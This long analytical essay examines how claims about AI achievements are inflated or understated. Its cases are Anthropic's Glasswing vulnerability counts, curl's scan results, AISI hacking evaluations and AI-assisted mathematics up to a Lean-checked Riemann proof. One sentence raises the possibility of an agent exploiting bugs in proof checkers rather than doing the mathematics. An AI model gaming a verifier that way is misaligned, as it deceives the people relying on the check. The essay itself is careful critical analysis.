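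The study's explanation is the more relevant part here, because Dogan's post wasn't false. The researchers compared rumours with a sample of the tweets that users had seen in the 60 days before they retweeted the rumours. False rumours were more novel, and people replied to them with more surprise. Vosoughi and colleagues say they can't show that novelty causes retweets. But if it does, every retelling of an AI success favours the version with fewer qualifications, because "a year's work in an hour" is more novel than "a decent prototype in an hour, by someone who knew the answer".

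Neither study is about AI, and recent studies of AI coverage give more mixed results. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI as We Describe It*, analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health. The material was mostly positive and became more so between late 2022 and late 2024. It focused on isolated episodes and contained little about risks. By contrast, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news about AI tends to draw cautionary lessons, largely because news in that region is more negative in general. The slant depends on the subject and on where the story appears, so readers can't correct for hype by the same amount every time.

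*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) compares engagement with 96 posts about AI and work. Posts from technology leaders and other optimists got about three times as much engagement as those from journalists and critics. The optimists, who included the heads of OpenAI and Google, also had about nine times as many followers, so the difference may only reflect their larger audiences. Bose adjusts for this by dividing engagement by the logarithm of the follower count, which still leaves the optimists ahead by 2.7 times, but a logarithm hardly changes between a large account and a very large one. Dividing by the follower count itself puts the critics ahead by about three times, though this probably overcorrects, because big accounts tend to get less engagement per follower. The difference vanished when Bose chose posts by keyword instead of by account, and it didn't appear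 on Reddit either.

### Reports of failure

The same forces act on stories in which AI goes wrong. Berger and Milkman tested the effect of anger on sharing by giving each of 45 people one of two versions of a real complaint against United Airlines. In "United Smashes Guitars", baggage handlers seemed not to care about a band's instruments and the airline refused to pay. In "United Dents Guitars", the handlers dropped them and the airline offered to help with the cost. Average willingness to share, on a seven-point scale, was 5.7 for the first version and 3.4 for the second. The experiment was small and measured what people said they would do, but the gap is large.

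Suppose coding agents delete two companies' databases. One vendor restores the data by the afternoon and apologises, and the other blames the customer. Many more people will probably hear about the second case, and those who follow such stories will come to overestimate how much damage these incidents usually do and how indifferent vendors usually are.

Absurd answers spread because they are funny. In a companion experiment, Berger and Milkman told 49 people about a sausage company that had hired either a farmer or a rabbi to promote its pork. Willingness to share the story was 2.9 with the farmer and 4.0 with the rabbi. A chatbot's ridiculous reply has the same appeal, and people can share a screenshot of it without explaining it.

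Ordinary failures have neither advantage. In the New York Times data, sadder articles were about 16% less likely to reach the list. Losing an afternoon to an agent that keeps trying the wrong fix is more sad than outrageous. Meiklejohn's disappointing sessions became public only because he mentioned them in a post about a success.

### Whether the errors cancel out

Readers can't count on corrections to undo exaggerated success stories, or on horror stories to balance the rest. Corrections can work when people see them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) describes four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which a language model argued for or against a conspiracy theory. The model could raise people's belief in the theory, and later corrections reversed the effect. But the experimenters could deliver the correction to the same people who had been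 misled, and nobody can do that with seven million X users.

A correction that arrives after a burst of attention will presumably find fewer readers. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked mentions of five families of AI models in 17 Bluesky communities. For four of the five, mentions jumped around events such as a new release and then fell back, while mentions of Claude rose in early 2026 and stayed high. The study didn't follow corrections. Dogan clarified quickly, within about two days, but newspapers were still printing the stronger version afterwards. Corrections also depend on somebody caring enough to ask questions. Her post drew that scrutiny, but a similar claim with 3,000 views might never be clarified.

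Stories about disasters don't reliably correct the impression that success stories give. Suppose an agent's users have 1,000 striking successes and 10 disasters in a month, and the public hears about 1% of the successes and all of the disasters. Readers see ten of each and may conclude that the agent is as likely to ruin a job as to do it brilliantly. They would also see ten of each if there had been 10 successes and 1,000 disasters, and the public had heard about all of the successes and 1% of the disasters.

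Even a balanced mix of success and failure stories wouldn't correct mistakes about particular results, because the stories are about different things. Hearing that an agent deleted a database may make someone less enthusiastic about coding agents, and their general opinion may become more accurate. But they still won't know how long Dogan would have taken to write her toy version by hand.

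## Unreported failures: the case of AI security research

The developer who built a social app in a week reported all 27 of his sessions with the agent, including the 25 that fell short. Most reports of success omit such a count, which is the denominator problem. In security research, outsiders can sometimes solve part of this problem, because anyone who finds a flaw in somebody else's program normally has to convince its maintainers, who know how many reports they turned down.

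### From suspicion to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make a program do harm. When an AI system searches code for vulnerabilities, a result can pass through six stages:

1. The system suspects a flaw, which at this point is only a candidate.
2. The finder, or a firm working for the finder, confirms that the problem is real.
3. The program's maintainers accept it as a vulnerability. They may instead decide that it is an ordinary bug, or that the program is working as they intended.
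4. The flaw gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public catalogue.
5. The maintainers release a fix.
6. Attackers use the flaw against real targets.

Flaws can skip stages. Some maintainers release a fix without asking for a CVE, and people search for flaws to keep them from reaching the last stage.

The success rate depends heavily on whether one counts reported vulnerabilities or confirmed ones. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software at the maintainers' request, sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations on phones, cars, games consoles and other devices. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he and his fellow maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three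 weren't bugs at all. The remaining report described a flaw that its own proposed fix would have created.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem and five (11%) pointed to a vulnerability. Both figures are accurate, so an admirer of the scanner could quote the first and a critic the second.

### Project Glasswing and its ledger

In early 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, and listed three. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, told a security mailing list that the three didn't appear to have CVEs and wondered about the others.

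On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public. In the launch announcement, Anthropic made a much bigger claim, reporting thousands of serious vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, searched public records for them that month. It found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers and one that named Glasswing.

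Missing public records didn't mean much a week or so after the launch, because finders usually keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that maintainers can fix it first. But this secrecy also meant that outsiders had to take the claim of thousands of flaws on trust. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic raised the figure to more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity that it and about 50 partners had found. It also began to publish a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings from its own searches of open-source code.

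The ledger partly solves the denominator problem. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they haven't changed. Anthropic never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding, so it can't quietly drop an entry that turns out to be wrong. But it only enters findings that it has reported or plans to report, so the ledger may leave out weak candidates.

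Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had produced 37,966 candidates by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, which gives Anthropic's published "true positive rate" of 94.2%. The company had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 and fixed 629.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) appeared a week later. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 7,349 findings in the ledger. He describes them as made public, although most show little more than a hash and a severity rating. Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates. (VulnCheck also gives 1,670 duplicates in one place, but only 1,654 fits the total.) Garrity wrote that the fix count "looks like a staggering failure". He had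 separately found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of two that attackers had exploited.

All the percentages below come from Anthropic's figures for the same day:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many candidates does the ledger show as fixed? | 217 ÷ 37,966 | 0.6% |
| How many ledger entries does it show as fixed? | 217 ÷ 7,349 | 3.0% |
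| The same, leaving out duplicates and withdrawals | 217 ÷ 5,276 | 4.1% |
| How many reported findings have maintainers fixed, by the dashboard's count? | 629 ÷ 5,087 | 12.4% |
| How many candidates have outside firms confirmed? | 6,009 ÷ 37,966 | 15.8% |
| How many reviewed candidates did they confirm? | 6,009 ÷ 6,376 | 94.2% |

The 0.6% figure is nearly useless as a measure of quality, because Anthropic hadn't yet told maintainers about 87% of the candidates, and they could hardly fix flaws they didn't know about. It does mean that the number of repaired flaws is at least 60 times smaller than the headline number of 38,000 findings.

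The 94.2% confirmation rate covers only the 17% of candidates that firms have reviewed, and Anthropic sends them the serious-looking ones first. The share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed one is wrong, to 99%, if every one is right. In May, Anthropic extrapolated from a reviewed group in which firms had confirmed 62.4% of candidates as high or critical in severity. It applied that rate to all 6,202 candidates that the model had rated high or critical, and estimated "nearly 3,900" serious flaws. The estimate is reliable only if the reviewed group was typical of the 6,202.

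The share of reports that lead to a fix is better measured by following one batch over time, since a report sent last week has had no time to lead to one. The public totals allow a rough version of this. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 fixes. By November it knew of 629 fixes. Even if all of those were for vulnerabilities reported by 22 May, only 39% of that batch would have been fixed after five months (ignoring any duplicates that Anthropic later removed). The true share is therefore between 6% and 39%, which is unimpressive but well above 0.6%.

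With so many totals, people mix them up. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, wrote that of 5,276 relevant vulnerabilities, "almost 13% (4866)" had reached maintainers. But 4,866 is 92% of 5,276 and almost 13% of all 37,966 candidates.

### How well VulnCheck's criticism holds up

In *Glasswing*, a German analysis published two days after VulnCheck's review, Cornelißen (2026) checked the review against the dashboard. He found the individual numbers correct but disputed several of its conclusions.

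The biggest dispute concerns fixes. Garrity used the ledger's count of 217, while the dashboard listed 629. He knew about this gap, because in September he had complained in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings and the ledger only 202. The gap matters a good deal for his claim that fixes have stalled. Between September and November the ledger's count rose by 15, but the dashboard's rose by 208, which is slow progress rather than a stall. It isn't clear why the two differ so much, and Anthropic deserves some blame for publishing both.

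Garrity also misread the jump from two duplicates to more than 1,600. He took it as proof of his warning that other people would discover the same flaws first if Anthropic held back its findings. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump is not evidence that other people had found the flaws. If more than a fifth of the ledger consisted of repeats, though, the 37,966 candidates may contain a great many too. Anthropic lowered its totals of reported and acknowledged findings in November after discovering the repeats. Garrity had better evidence for his warning in September, when he found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

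Anthropic uses "withdrawn" for findings it has retracted, for known issues, and for entries whose details it has edited, since an edit produces a new hash. A withdrawn finding is therefore not necessarily false. A finding that nobody has marked as fixed may also be real and still waiting for a volunteer to get to it.

Outsiders also can't count every fix. The ledger covers open-source software, and companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without disclosing who found the flaw. According to Anthropic, Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the ledger's total of 217. Most of the partners' other results are public only as round numbers relayed by Anthropic, so they are a reason to distrust the ledger's total but don't supply a better one.

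VulnCheck's 442 CVEs shouldn't be divided by the 37,966 candidates either. Garrity collected them from several public sources, including the records of changes to Linux, whereas Anthropic's own count is 230 CVEs plus 503 GitHub advisories. He also takes the low number of exploited flaws, two, as a sign that attackers have little use for what Anthropic finds. But a dangerous flaw never enters that count if maintainers fix it in time and users install the patch promptly, so the count could be low because the flaws are trivial or because the defensive programme is working well.

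Other parts of the criticism are valid. Anthropic's true positive rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and ones that maintainers will probably never fix, and Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. Exaggerated severity is a bigger problem. The launch announcement relied on counts of high and critical flaws, so exaggeration undermines it more than slow repair does. In September, Garrity found that among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers usually give a rating when they publish an advisory, so this comparison mostly leaves out the findings they dismissed, and the exaggeration across all reports may well be larger.

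Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement. Its staff do have relevant experience. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, says they check thousands of supposed attack programs on GitHub each year and in 2026 have accepted only about 45% as genuine. Most of the rejects contain no working attack code. This work gives them good reason to be suspicious of large unverified counts, but they also benefit when others are suspicious. Cornelißen has a stake too, since he runs a small AI scanning project of his own and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The main figures are public, so readers can redo the division themselves without having to judge who is more honest.

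### What curl's experience can show

One widely quoted verdict on Mythos came from Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and has led it for almost thirty years. He had taken up Glasswing's offer of access, but after weeks of delay he accepted an offer from somebody who already had the model to run it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and send him the results. He describes this first scan in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) and in a post earlier that month.

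The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, though only the AI had confirmed them. Curl's security team spent some hours reviewing the list and confirmed one vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that was already documented and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing", because he had seen no evidence that it found flaws any better than earlier tools.

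The same post contains a lot of praise that people rarely quote with that phrase. The report also explained about twenty ordinary bugs well, with hardly any false alarms. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg thought all the modern AI tools were far better than traditional code checkers. He added that curl was just one project and that Mythos might do much better on others.

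Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in existence, and AI tools had just examined it, so even an excellent flaw-finder might find very little. The result therefore provides almost no evidence of how Mythos would do on the neglected software that makes up much of the internet. It is better evidence of whether Mythos was far ahead of the earlier tools, because a much stronger tool should find flaws they missed, if there were any.

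They had missed many vulnerabilities. By late May, curl had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reports that the June release fixed 18, one of them 25 years old. Aisle, a security company with its own AI system, had found six. This is only modest evidence against a large lead for Mythos, because a single scan doesn't show what the model could do with more time or better instructions.

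An empty result was even less informative. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Aisle then sent 29 reports, and within days the maintainers had accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents this as a six-to-nil win for his company. The comparison's one real merit as a test is that Stenberg had published the empty results before Aisle's existed. But the maintainers had already fixed what Mythos found earlier, so the comparison leaves out those finds. Fort also doesn't say what happened to the other 23 reports.

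On 15 September, three weeks after the empty list, the maintainers received a report so serious that they brought their next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the release would fix one high-severity flaw and 21 less severe ones. The high-severity flaw was curl's first since October 2023. Once the fix was out, Stenberg explained that a researcher at Anthropic had found it using OSS Scanner.

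It is harder to say how many of the 22 were found by AI, because Stenberg's announcement doesn't break them down by finder. He wrote later in the autumn that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months and that all of them involved AI to some extent. AI therefore probably had a part in nearly all of the 22, but that could mean anything from finding the flaw to writing up what a person had found.

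The November batch had 45 reports, with five minor vulnerabilities. Stenberg called the findings trivial and said that curl might reconsider taking part if later reports were similar. His posts are consistent, since each judges one batch. But someone who read only the May post would think Mythos was mostly hype, while reading only about September would leave the impression that Anthropic had the best flaw-finding tool available. Stenberg describes 51 reports from Anthropic's tools across the three batches, of which the maintainers accepted seven, including the worst flaw in three years.

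Stenberg's broader observations deserve more weight than any of these episodes, because he sees every report sent to curl, including the bad ones. In 2025 he was complaining about invented flaws. By May 2026 reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and their quality was much higher. He says that worthless reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and by late November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year. This is good evidence of a trend, because he has no product to promote and has reason to resent the heavy workload. But even he can't see how many people used an AI to look for flaws in curl, found nothing and moved on.

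### Tests with a known number of attempts

Counting every attempt requires a controlled test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives AI models hacking exercises and reports how many times it ran each one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. No model had completed an exercise at that level before April 2025.

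AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A practitioner who had watched one of the three successes could truthfully have written that the AI took over an entire network by itself, but that account would have left out the seven failures that AISI reported. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%.

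A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. Luck could easily account for the difference, since the interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 26% to 88%. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that such models now succeed almost every time on the longest of its simpler exercises, so those exercises can no longer show how good the models are.

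The simulated networks were easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody defended them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The attempts also had a spending limit, and the results were still improving when the model reached it, so the scores may understate what an attacker with more money could do.

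These results don't settle the argument over Glasswing, because exploiting a flaw and finding one are different skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on each. For exploiting flaws, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Stenberg's scan isn't evidence against that estimate, because he was judging how well the model found flaws.

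To assess gains in finding vulnerabilities, Epoch AI looked at 21 large organisations and software projects. In May 2026 their published vulnerabilities of high or critical severity were 262% above the 2025 average. The rise began when Mythos Preview came out, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Glasswing, so people were searching much harder than before. Epoch AI therefore leaves open how much better Mythos is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thinks the clearer gains are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, though the claim about judgement seems at odds with the inflated severity ratings that Garrity later found.

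The Firefox results raise the same difficulty. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mythos Preview found 271, about twelve times as many, but the comparison doesn't account for how much computing time and staff effort went into each search. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of spending would require giving both models the same budget and the same unrepaired code, and having maintainers decide which reports to accept without knowing which model produced them.

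## Human help and earlier work: the case of AI-assisted research

It is easy to tell whether a model has passed a hacking exercise, because the examiners hid the text it has to retrieve. Research offers no such answer key. When somebody reports that an AI system made a discovery, the result may be wrong, or right but decades old, or right and new but mostly the work of the person at the keyboard. Five questions separate these possibilities:

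- Is the result correct?
- Is it new?
- Who chose the problem?
- Who steered the attempt and repaired its mistakes?
- How many attempts did it take, and how many other problems did the same system fail to solve?

A result is a discovery only if it is correct and new. How much of the credit belongs to the AI depends partly on who chose the problem and how much people steered the work. The number of attempts is again the denominator of the success rate.

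### Old answers to "open" problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces Weil's post to one by the mathematician Mark Sellke, who had said only that the ten were "listed as open".

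Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him as saying that "open" on his site means he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil later deleted the post.

Bloom says the papers did solve the problems, so the claim was wrong only about the solutions being new. Finding a paper that the person who maintains the list had missed is useful, but it is evidence that GPT-5 can search the literature, not that it can prove theorems.

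People with no commercial interest have made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price got a proof of Problem 333 from GPT-5.2. Barreto posted it on Christmas morning 2025, saying that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of the kind, and asked everyone to search the literature more thoroughly. By 4 January the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one.

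That month a team led by Google DeepMind gave a rough idea of how common such rediscoveries were. It ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Based on that nine-in-thirteen share, a reader who heard in early 2026 that AI had settled an "open" Erdős problem, and didn't know whether anyone had searched the literature, should have guessed that someone had already solved it.

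### The hypothesis that took two days

In February 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, told the BBC about a test of Google's "co-scientist", an AI system that proposes scientific hypotheses. His team had spent about a decade studying how some antibiotic-resistant bacteria emerge. Part of the answer was that certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species by taking tails from different viruses. The co-scientist proposed the same idea in two days, along with others the team found promising, according to Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years*. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

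Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that it can take decades to find out whether an AI-generated hypothesis is right. They avoided this delay by asking the co-scientist a question that the team had already answered in the laboratory but had not published. They could judge its answer at once, and the co-scientist couldn't have copied it from a published paper.

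The co-scientist could, however, have found most of the ingredients in published work. New Scientist later reported that the team had published a paper in 2023 on how this family of DNA elements steals virus tails, and that the co-scientist had that paper to work from. At the time, the researchers thought the elements could only take tails from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements can also pick up tails floating outside cells. The AI therefore had much less left to work out than a decade's research, and New Scientist suggested that it may have succeeded because it missed the supposed limitation that had held the researchers back. Penadés said that everything was already published "but in different bits", which the system had put together.

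Combining scattered findings is real scientific work, so the hypothesis was at least partly new. The choice of problem weakens the story more. Penadés explained in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that his team realised it had to set questions it had already explored. It therefore picked a question that it knew had a good answer and could word it with hindsight, advantages that a scientist at the start of that decade did not have. The ten years also included confirming the idea by experiment, whereas the two days covered only proposing it.

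The team also asked the co-scientist only one question. If the team had listed ten unpublished findings and asked about all of them, the number of correct answers would have given some idea of how often the co-scientist is right.

### Success rates and the cost of failures

Mathematicians have run tests of that kind. In the January sweep, Gemini solved 4 of 700 problems (0.6%). A separate DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 (2.5%), at a few hundred dollars per problem. Part of the increase may be due to the choice of problems, because the second team tried only those that somebody had already written out in formal logic.

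Erdős problems also vary enormously in difficulty, and some had never attracted much attention. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom picked 68 unsolved ones that he thought were both important and hard. Five models got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra's success rate was 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of under 0.5% to about 10% for problems like these.

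Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and reported the results separately. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. It solved one problem in six out of six attempts and another in four out of four, while all 172 attempts on the other problems outside those five failed. Its success therefore seems to depend much more on the problem than on luck. Someone who saw Astra solve the first of these problems could expect it to do so again, but would have learned little about its chances on a different problem.

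The cheapest of these solutions cost $47. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Either $47 or $44,000 could fairly be reported as the cost of having an AI solve an important Erdős problem. A practitioner would see the $47 on the bill for the successful run.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each on a question that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and put the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. It also called the results a selection. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre España's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compares this to winning 20,000 euros in the Christmas lottery and mentioning only the 20-euro winning ticket, when one might have spent 5,000 euros on tickets. As the expert says, the proofs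 are just as good either way, but a price that leaves out failed attempts understates the cost of getting them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failures on other major problems, though the company hadn't disclosed how many.

### Results that overtook the doubters

Weil's post gave readers a reason to be wary of OpenAI's later claims about open problems. On September 21, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but outsiders could not yet check most of the results.

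On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. One paper concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, holds that all the zeros in a certain strip lie on its centre line. Until October nobody could rule out zeros in more than a sliver of that strip. The model proved that a quarter of the strip contains none, and the proof passes the check in Lean.

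Sceptics had learned from 2025 that AI "solutions" were already in older papers, so their doubt was reasonable on 21 September, but it was badly out of date by 7 October.

This time OpenAI also reported how many problems it had tried the model on, about 4,000. The 372 results are therefore 9% of the total, and the full solutions about 6%. Leech and colleagues call this insanely impressive but point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had implied a rate of 45%.

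OpenAI withdrew three papers within days, because of a sign error, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. People also quote a figure of 42% for the share that Lean had checked, which Signal Desk reports as 300 of 719 manuscripts. Many problems have more than one manuscript, so we can't infer from this what share of the 372 problems Lean had covered.

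The release also seems to have needed little human steering. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American, which contrasts this with the company's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That solution took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. The average October result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If the failures used as much as the successes, the whole effort used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per result, which is still modest. OpenAI says the zeta result, from the most celebrated paper in the release, didn't come from the standard procedure, so it is a poor guide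 to what one prompt can do.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. A prompt can contain much of the solution, as with the orchestrator that Dogan described to Claude Code. A week before the release, AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, had asked AI companies in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) to publish the prompts, time and estimated cost for every result. The group also asked them to disclose how they had chosen the problems and how many comparable ones their models had failed to solve.

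### Why a machine-checked proof needs no trusted narrator

Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people who can't judge the mathematics now post 100- to 200-page papers that AI wrote and checked, and that no human has read or ever will. A reader who doesn't want to spend months on such a paper has to rely on someone's word. Even OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's attempts at ten research problems set by outside mathematicians, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

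A proof in Lean avoids the difficulty because a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how honest they are or what they hope to gain.

The most extreme case so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks:

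1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported running it successfully.
3. The code proves that statement and not a doctored one. Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version. This matters because someone could quietly change a definition and make a famous conjecture trivially true.
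4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that these match four questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the proof appeared. Nobody could therefore have tailored the test to this result.

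In the earlier formula for false reports, *f* was the chance that somebody reports a success that never happened. Here a false proof would have to get past every checker, so *f* is close to zero no matter who reports it. Alpöge works for the company whose model he used, which would be a reason for caution about almost anything else he said about the model, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

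Using several checkers helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others too. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models got very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people used them to find a burst of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. An agent could in theory exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner has never seen one try unless asked to.

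That day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford also posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, written without AI, of a more general form of the same hypothesis. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft. Vakil's readers, using AI models, reported problems in it within about eight hours. Experts may take months to reach a verdict on 940 pages of prose, whereas volunteers with computers needed a day to check 17 million lines that nobody had read.

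### What the Lean file leaves open

A successful check covers the Lean file, not the accompanying paper. Torres summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem in the file can therefore be proved even if the written argument has a gap. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Experts had done this for the Riemann hypothesis long before, but Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release of the October results that no one had yet done it for those.

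Lean doesn't test whether a result is new either. A Lean version of the proof of Problem 333 would have passed every check, even though Erdős had settled the problem 48 years earlier.

The file also contains no reliable record of how people arrived at the proof, so the reader must again rely on someone's account. Alpöge says that he started in an easier area of mathematics and then steered Claude towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Torres, drawing on Quanta's coverage, describes months of repeated work under expert guidance, unlike the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results.

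Both "Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis" and "a mathematician proved it using a computer" therefore leave out a good deal. Alpöge very probably wouldn't have proved it without AI, since generations of mathematicians had failed. It is harder to say whether Claude would have succeeded without Alpöge. Anthropic has described an earlier attempt in which somebody asked Claude to prove the hypothesis and it failed, though it produced a lesser new result. The set-up was different, so that attempt can't show how much Alpöge's guidance added. A better test would run the same model on the same problem with the same computing budget, once with an expert and once without, and ideally repeat this on several unsolved problems.

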